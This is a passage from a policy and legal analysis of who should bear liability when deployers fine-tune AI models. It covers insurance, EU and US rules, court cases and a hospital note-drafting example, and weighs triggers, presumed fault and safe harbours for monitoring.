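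These exclusions apply whether a company trains a model or uses it unchanged. A deployer cannot regain cover by going back to the base model, so the exclusions discourage using AI at all more than they discourage customising it. They also remove any discount for monitoring, because the insurer no longer has a financial interest in how well the model works.

Specialist insurers, by contrast, price the model's performance. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses a model first, and the policy pays for certain losses if the model later performs worse than expected. If the hospital's model omitted a drug in 1% of notes at the assessment and in 3% a year later, the hospital could claim for the decline, but it would need regular measurements to prove it. If the rate had been 3% from the beginning, there would be no decline to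 claim for. Retraining the model every night would make the original assessment out of date almost immediately, so an insurer would have to assess the retraining process as well.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, also connects insurance with testing. It published a standard for AI agents in 2025 and arranges cover for companies whose agents pass independent tests. This could allow an insurer to verify monitoring and charge less for it, which was not possible in the earlier insurance example. But companies that volunteer for such tests are probably more careful than average, so a low rate of claims among them would not show that the insurance had made them careful.

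### How many companies fine-tune and how many monitor

Fine-tuning was already uncommon before the new European rules. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers in 2024 and reported that companies had fine-tuned only 9% of their production models, while 51% of companies used retrieval. Those figures are old for this field, and Menlo invests in AI companies, but the difference is large.

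Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, asked 100 chief information officers about their AI use in 2025. It reported that fine-tuning had become less important, mainly because base models had improved and could take longer instructions. Writing instructions was cheaper than fine-tuning and often worked as well, and a company could reuse the instructions when it changed supplier. Legal exposure was not among the main reasons it gave. Lorica describes some businesses that still train models heavily because their data is unusual enough.

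The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service will reduce the number of fine-tuned models, regardless of what its customers think about liability. Some customers may switch to fine-tuning downloaded weights, where neither OpenAI nor anyone counting its customers will see them.

Companies that have become providers in the EU by modifying a model are even harder to count. They have to publish summaries of the training data they added, but they have to notify the Commission only if the model has systemic risk. A researcher would have to find the summaries one by one, and would still miss companies that crossed the threshold without realising it or ignored their duties.

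Monitoring is better documented in hospitals. In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey of American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked it for bias. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to have done these checks.

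That last result suggests that involvement and supervision go together, but it may partly reflect resources. Hospitals with the staff to build a model also have the staff to test one, and richer hospitals checked more too. The survey also concerned predictive models, which usually produce a score that a hospital can compare with what happened to the patient. Checking a discharge note for omissions takes more work. A hospital that evaluates a model once also may not monitor it every week.

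### Cases about who built or configured a system

Courts have decided some claims without asking who trained the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, which did not help its defence.

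In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against him at many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let part of the claim proceed against Workday, reasoning that employers had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a vendor cannot rely on the defence that its customers make the hiring decisions.

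A case against Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, more closely resembles the relationship between developer and deployer. After a 14-year-old user killed himself, his mother sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component to proceed. The complaint alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether that was true.

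If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could increase its liability by helping customers adapt a model. It might then offer less help with safety testing, much as franchisors said they had given local owners less help with staff. Or it might decide that it was safest to watch customers more closely, as some banks did with their borrowers.

### Separating liability from other causes

Nobody can attribute a rise or fall in fine-tuning to liability without a comparison group, because base models improve, prices change and suppliers close services while the law is changing.

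One way to test whether the law deters companies from fine-tuning is to compare those just below and just above a legal threshold. A threshold based on the number of employees would work better than the Commission's compute threshold, which few deployers will be near. Under Colorado's 2024 text, a company with 49 employees could lose an exemption by training a system on its own data, while a company with 50 had no such exemption. If the risk of losing the exemption deterred companies, those just below the threshold would fine-tune less often than those just above it.

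If 6% of the smaller companies and 9% of the larger ones fine-tuned models, a study would need about 1,200 companies in each group to detect the difference reliably. Some American employment and health insurance rules also begin at 50 employees, so researchers should make the same comparison in a state without the AI law and subtract any difference they find there.

If some countries miss the deadline of 9 December 2026 for adopting the new Product Liability Directive, researchers could also compare how fine-tuning changes in hospitals there and in countries that adopt it on time. Hospitals suit this comparison because most treat their patients in one country, whereas a software company that sells across Europe has to consider the strictest law it faces. If the share of hospitals that fine-tune models fell from 20% to 16% in the early countries and from 20% to 19% in the late ones, the law's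 estimated effect would be a fall of three percentage points. The closure of a fine-tuning service would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out.

To see whether supervision changed too, the researchers would need to record how much time hospitals spent checking notes, and have independent doctors review a sample from each hospital. Data collection should start well before the late countries change their laws, because hospitals there know the new rules are coming and may adjust early. That would make the two groups look more alike, and the study would underestimate the effect.

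## When responsibility should transfer

Such comparisons will take years, but legislators are already choosing rules. Most proposals would sometimes hold a deployer responsible for a model it has changed. They differ on what the deployer must have done before it becomes responsible, and on how much responsibility the developer should keep.

### Keeping the main duties with the developer

Williams and colleagues would put the main regulatory duties on developers, who are fewer and have more resources than the thousands of organisations that modify their models. A developer would have to identify which modifications could raise the risk too much, and add safeguards where it can. Governments would also issue voluntary guidance and watch for harm from modified models.

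If that proved insufficient, some modifiers would get duties of their own. Williams and colleagues sketch a test with three questions:

- Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no extra duties.
- Did the modifier significantly alter the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly?
- Did the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could create unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a large gain in ability at dangerous tasks?

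Anyone who modifies a covered model and answers yes to either of the last two questions would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk is still acceptable or that they have dealt with it. Similarly, a company that retrofits an aircraft must certify how the new part affects the whole plane.

Developers often cannot do what the proposal asks. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for downloadable models, and that developers might respond by forbidding all modifications. They would therefore vary the duties according to how a developer releases its model, and use the three questions as a backstop.

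The second question is also weak because it depends on what the modifier knew. Qi and colleagues showed that customers can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and a company that never tests its fine-tuned model will not know it has done this. The third question would cover such a company only if "reasons to believe" includes what a careful company would have learned from published research.

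The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, applies a similar approach to damages. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. The bill would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability under it. OpenAI's standard terms require customers to do this for many claims.

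Under this bill, a developer could be treated as the manufacturer of a model that fails because a hospital fine-tuned it on notes the developer never saw. The developer might then stop offering fine-tuning or releasing weights. The bill partly deals with this by making deployers jointly liable where their conduct helped cause the harm, so a developer that has paid the patient can recover the hospital's share. But the parties would need records to establish that share. The bill requires developers to keep test results and logs for six years and lets courts hold missing records against them. It places no matching duty on hospitals, even though only the hospital can record the outputs of a downloaded model it runs.

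### Fine-tuning as a change in what a model can do

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, starts from the opposite premise. Zhang argues that current law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use, when it changes a model's behaviour, its risks and its fitness for a particular setting. Zhang calls this "capability reconfiguration" and proposes a liability framework with five elements:

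1. Responsibility depends on the ability to control the model.
2. The duty of care lasts through the whole fine-tuning process and adapts as it goes on.
3. Training data has its own liability rules.
4. For new capabilities, the standard is what was objectively foreseeable.
5. Fine-tuners must disclose risks and keep records.

The framework addresses four problems. Fine-tuning can add new biases to those of the base model, have effects beyond the intended task, produce a model unsuited to its setting, and split responsibility among several parties. The hospital could face all four. For example, training on its old notes might cause the model to omit details that the base model would have included, on top of those it already misses.

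One objection to transferring responsibility is that much fine-tuning reconfigures the model very little. In Aarau, physicians rated the fine-tuned model barely above one given only instructions and sample notes. Zhang's first element helps address this objection. A clinic that uploads notes to a hosted service controls the notes but not the weights, so it could be responsible for bad notes without being responsible for everything the model does.

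The fourth element improves on the second question in Williams and colleagues' test, because a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of a risk it should have foreseen.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Any responsibility that stays with the developer can be strict or fault-based. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI with blasting or keeping a tiger, where the law makes people pay for harm even if they were careful. Weil has also argued that negligence law fails when a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer missed.

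Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a serious unresolved risk can itself be negligent. A British judge made the same point about cricket in 1951, saying that if people cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. In each case, the developer had said that it took reasonable precautions.

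Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that developers are not paid for many of the benefits society gets from these models. A developer that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withhold too much. This matters for further training because a cautious developer can withhold the weights. The argument also applies to a hospital that fine-tunes a model, since better notes mainly benefit its patients.

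Victims find it harder to prove carelessness than to prove harm. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide, without further evidence of the developer's conduct. A stronger version would make the developer prove it was careful.

Very large harms weaken both types of liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show each programme's cost plus the expected harm, first counting the harm in full and then only up to what the developer can pay.

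| Programme cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the cheapest programme. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to do better, and it does if courts require the middle programme, because the developer would rather spend $50 million and owe nothing than face an expected cost of $60 million. But if courts require the best programme, the developer will still choose the cheapest, since complying costs $200 million. These figures support Ramakrishnan's conclusion that developers also need regulation.

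The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) favours strict liability for catastrophes, which it defines as, for example, at least 100 deaths from one event or within 12 months. The proposal exempts deployers, but a developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions. One patient's stroke is far below this threshold, but deaths from a defect shared across many hospitals might reach it. If hospitals drafted ten million notes a year with versions of one model, and omissions killed one patient for every 100,000 notes, 100 patients would die each year.

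In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu also prefers fault-based liability and argues that calling an AI activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability.

### A negligence shield for users

Pearson's proposal in *Whodunit?* would benefit the doctor who signed the faulty note most. People who use AI would be liable for harm it causes only if they were at least reckless, meaning that they thought of the risk and ignored it. Negligence would not be enough. Pearson would move responsibility to the companies that develop and sell the model, because they understand it best and can prevent mistakes most cheaply. Pearson rejects the comparison with parents, since people have thousands of years of experience with children and very little with language models.

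A user would lose the shield if they had technical expertise in AI, had seen the same model cause similar harm before, or deliberately used a model obviously designed to be dangerous. A hospital whose staff can fine-tune a model would probably lose it because of their expertise.

The shield discourages users from learning about a model's errors. A doctor who has learned that the model's omissions harmed a patient loses protection the next time, while a colleague who never checks may keep it. Pearson replies that the shield exists only because users don't understand AI, and that experienced users should be more careful. This is fair to someone who comes across an error by chance, but an organisation can choose how hard to look for errors. Pearson would also take into account what users should have known, which would help if courts applied it firmly.

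Developers could also remove users' liability shield by requiring a tutorial at sign-up. Pearson sees this as an advantage, since it would make companies think about what they are releasing. But a short tutorial could shift liability to doctors without improving the notes.

### Comparing the triggers

The proposals use different triggers to transfer responsibility. The table compares five of these triggers by whether a court can check them, whether they deter useful adaptation, whether they punish deployers for looking for faults, and whether they leave developers a reason to build safely.

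| Trigger | Can a court check it? | Does it deter useful adaptation? | Does it punish looking? | Does the developer keep a reason to build safely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Yes, if both parties disclose their figures | Rarely, because few deployers come near a high threshold | No | Yes, below the threshold |
| Any change of weights | Yes, easily | Yes, strongly | Indirectly, by penalising the repair of faults | Very little, once a customer trains the model |
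| Change of purpose | Usually, from documents and actual use | Only for new uses | No | Yes, for the uses it intends |
| Measured rise in risk | Only with the base version and reliable tests | Little, if the deployer pays only for the rise | Yes, unless missing tests count against the deployer | Yes, for the base model's own faults |
| Practical control | Partly, from contracts and access rights | Somewhat, if deployers avoid taking control | Yes, if monitoring counts as control | Yes, for what only it can fix |

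One test for whether responsibility should transfer is how much compute the modifier used. Williams and colleagues point out that a modifier can stop training just below a compute threshold, and that modifications that use little compute can be dangerous. Orrick adds that a model modified with less compute than the EU's threshold can have new biases and out-of-date documentation. Hacker and Holweg therefore combine compute with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether a modification creates or increases a risk.

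Responsibility could transfer whenever a customer changes the model's weights. An expert can check for a change by comparing two files, but a developer could easily abuse the rule by having every customer run a few minutes of pointless training at installation, which would pass on its liability. The rule would also discourage a hospital from correcting a model's omissions.

If a **change of purpose** transfers responsibility, as it does under Article 25 of the AI Act, going back to the base model does not prevent the transfer. But a general-purpose model has no clear original purpose, and developers can rule out risky uses in their documentation while still profiting from them.

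Some American bills base the transfer of responsibility on what the developer expected. The AI LEAD Act, in the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the product's purpose, function, design or use. A company that sells fine-tuning has authorised it, so its ordinary customers should not become developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a February bill, instead requires a "material and substantial change".

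The AI LEAD Act might still make it risky to modify a model. According to the National Law Review, deployers can ask a court to dismiss a claim if the developer is available and solvent. If a deployer that makes an unauthorised modification loses this protection, the bill would recreate the jump in liability that leads deployers to use the base model instead. The bill would also give hospitals that use an unmodified model little reason to monitor it.

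Responsibility could transfer to the deployer when its further training measurably raises the model's risk. This test is the closest to what matters in law, but a deployer could avoid it by never measuring the risk. Courts could solve this by presuming that the modification caused the fault unless the deployer kept the base version and compared it with the modified one. Experts may still disagree about the test results.

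A test of practical control, which asks who could have taken each precaution, works better than one based only on who holds the weights. A weights-only test may seem unfair to open models, as Williams and colleagues note, and it misses customers who train models through hosted services. The law should also state that monitoring a model does not by itself count as controlling it. Congress made a similar rule for lenders in 1996.

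### Three versions of the hospital case

The triggers give different results depending on where the fault came from. In the first version of the case, the base model already tended to omit blood thinners, and the hospital discovered this only because light fine-tuning made the drafts good enough to use. In the second, the hospital's old notes taught the model to omit them. In the third, the model was sound at first but deteriorated as it learned every night from doctors' corrections.

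| Trigger | Fault already in the base model | Fault caused by the hospital's notes | Fault from learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Any change of weights | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| Change of purpose | Depends on the intended use | Depends on the intended use | Depends on the intended use |
| Measured rise in risk | Developer | Hospital, for the rise | Hospital, if the comparison is with a fixed early version |
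| Practical control | Developer, and the hospital once it knows | Mainly the hospital | Whoever can stop the learning |

Compute, weights and purpose don't distinguish the cases, because none of them depends on what caused the omission. A measured rise in risk does distinguish them, but only when considered together with the other facts.

In the first case, the developer should pay for harm from the defect it supplied. The hospital could be negligent too, because a careful hospital might have found the defect before using the model. Its legal position would be much weaker if it kept using the model after finding out. The discovery is also valuable to every other hospital using the same base model.

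In the second, suppose training raised the omission rate from 2% to 10%, as in the earlier example. If the hospital had to pay for everything, it would be paying for the 2% that the developer's model would have omitted anyway. The hospital and the developer should be jointly liable to the patient and divide the damages roughly four to one. If the developer hosted the training and released the tuned model without testing it, the developer should pay a larger share.

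The third case is the hardest to measure. Suppose the omission rate rises from 1% to 3% over 100 nights. No practical test comparing each version with the previous one would detect a rise of 0.02 percentage points a night, so the hospital needs to compare the current model with a fixed early version. At 50 notes a week, reviewing the 800 or so needed to tell 1% from 3% would take 16 weeks, longer than the deterioration itself. The hospital could instead run 800 saved cases through the current model every week and use software to check the drafts against the patients' prescriptions.

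A vendor should answer for the deterioration if it designed the nightly learning and the hospital cannot turn it off, but if the hospital runs the training itself, the hospital should answer for it. The best trigger therefore combines the measured rise, which shows how much harm the change caused, with practical control, which shows who should have prevented it.

### Transfer by degrees

Responsibility for an AI model could shift on a sliding scale, unlike parents' liability in Belgium, which lightens in one step when a child turns 16. Hacker and Holweg would make regulatory duties grow with the extent of the modification and with the likelihood and severity of harm. They recommend an engineering method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which ranks faults by severity, frequency and how easily they can be detected. A missing blood thinner would rank high even if this fault were rare, because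 it can be fatal and is easy to overlook.

Damages can also move by degrees. In the earlier example of a single deployer, strict liability for all the harm made the deployer go back to the base model. Let *s* be the share of the damages it pays if it customises. In thousands of euros a year, its gain from each option is:

- Base model: 0
- Customised, unmonitored: 12 − 30*s*
- Customised and monitored: 7 − 10*s*

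Customising and monitoring is the deployer's best option if *s* is between 25% and 70%. A share of 30% meets this condition and leaves the developer with 70%, which was enough to make a more robust model worth building in the two-party example. A partial transfer can therefore work even if a full transfer does not.

It still depends on victims being able to trace the harm. If they can trace only a fifth of the harm from an unmonitored model, the middle line becomes 12 − 6*s*. This is higher than 7 − 10*s* for every share, so the deployer never monitors.

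If liability increased with the amount of training, as it would have under the European Parliament's 2017 resolution, people would be discouraged from training a model further to correct it. Making them liable only for the risk they add avoids this problem. Under that rule, the hospital pays nothing in the first version of its case and about 80% in the second.

On its own, liability for added risk gives the hospital no reward for making a model safer than the original, but the developer may provide one. In the single-deployer example, monitoring reduces expected harm from the base model's 20 to 10. A developer that is liable for the base model's risk would save 10, so it could pay the deployer's monitoring costs of 5 and still be better off. The developer would need to verify the monitoring, and enough of the harm would have to be traceable for it to actually save that money.

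### Presumed fault and the monitoring defence

Presumed fault would deal directly with deployers that avoid keeping evidence. If its model omitted a drug and injured a patient, the hospital could escape liability only by proving that it:

- tested the model on its own kinds of cases before using it;
- kept the base version and each later version;
- checked a sample of drafts regularly;
- corrected, restricted or withdrew the model when the results got worse.

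The presumption should apply whether or not the hospital has trained the model. Otherwise the hospital could avoid it by going back to the base model.

Presuming fault does not help patients who never discover that a model wrote the note. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm, or that do not hire independent investigators. If the same rule applied to deployers, it would work much like the larger fines Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed for companies that did not investigate.

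The greatest danger of this defence is that monitoring becomes paperwork. A hospital could buy a standard monitoring plan and file weekly reports that nobody reads. Under a useful rule in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, a safety control that exists on paper but is impractical in real conditions does not by itself protect a developer from liability.

Courts could also ask for evidence of results. Suppose the hospital secretly adds one faulty draft a week to those its doctors review, and software removes any they miss before it reaches a patient's record. Catching 47 of the 52 planted errors in a year would be much better evidence of careful review than a signed policy would be, while catching only 20 would show the hospital that its reviews are not working. Someone outside the team should write the planted drafts, because staff might otherwise learn to recognise them.

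The cost of this could lead small clinics to return to the base model. Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance for small companies without reducing their liability. Applied to the defence, their proposal could let clinics share test cases or rely on the host's tests, while each still checks some of its own notes.

### A safe harbour for reporting

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, distinguishes ordinary liability, safe harbours that give companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure, and compensation funds that pay victims without proof of fault. A safe harbour for AI companies should avoid the flaw in the one Congress gave lenders in 1996, which did not require them to monitor their borrowers.

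A safe harbour for deployers should therefore require them to act on serious faults. The hospital could qualify by reporting such a fault to the developer and a regulator within a fixed time, preserving the version of the model involved, and stopping the use that caused the fault. In return, it would avoid fines and extra damages. Patients would still receive compensation and have access to the underlying logs, but they could not use the report itself as an admission of fault. A hospital that reported a fault but kept using the model unchanged would lose the protection.

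The safe harbour would be most useful for faults in the base model. When one hospital finds such a fault, patients elsewhere get much of the benefit, but the hospital bears the cost and legal risk of investigating it. The developer must also be able to warn its other customers. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from European food law, which requires each business to know who supplied a product and which businesses received it next. With similar records for AI models, a report from one hospital could reach others that had fine-tuned the same base model.

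Hospitals might also report every odd sentence their models produce to protect themselves, leaving the regulator with more reports than it can read. Requiring each report to include an example that reproduces the fault and an estimate of how often it occurs would filter out many of these. Hospitals would also have to examine their models to use the safe harbour.
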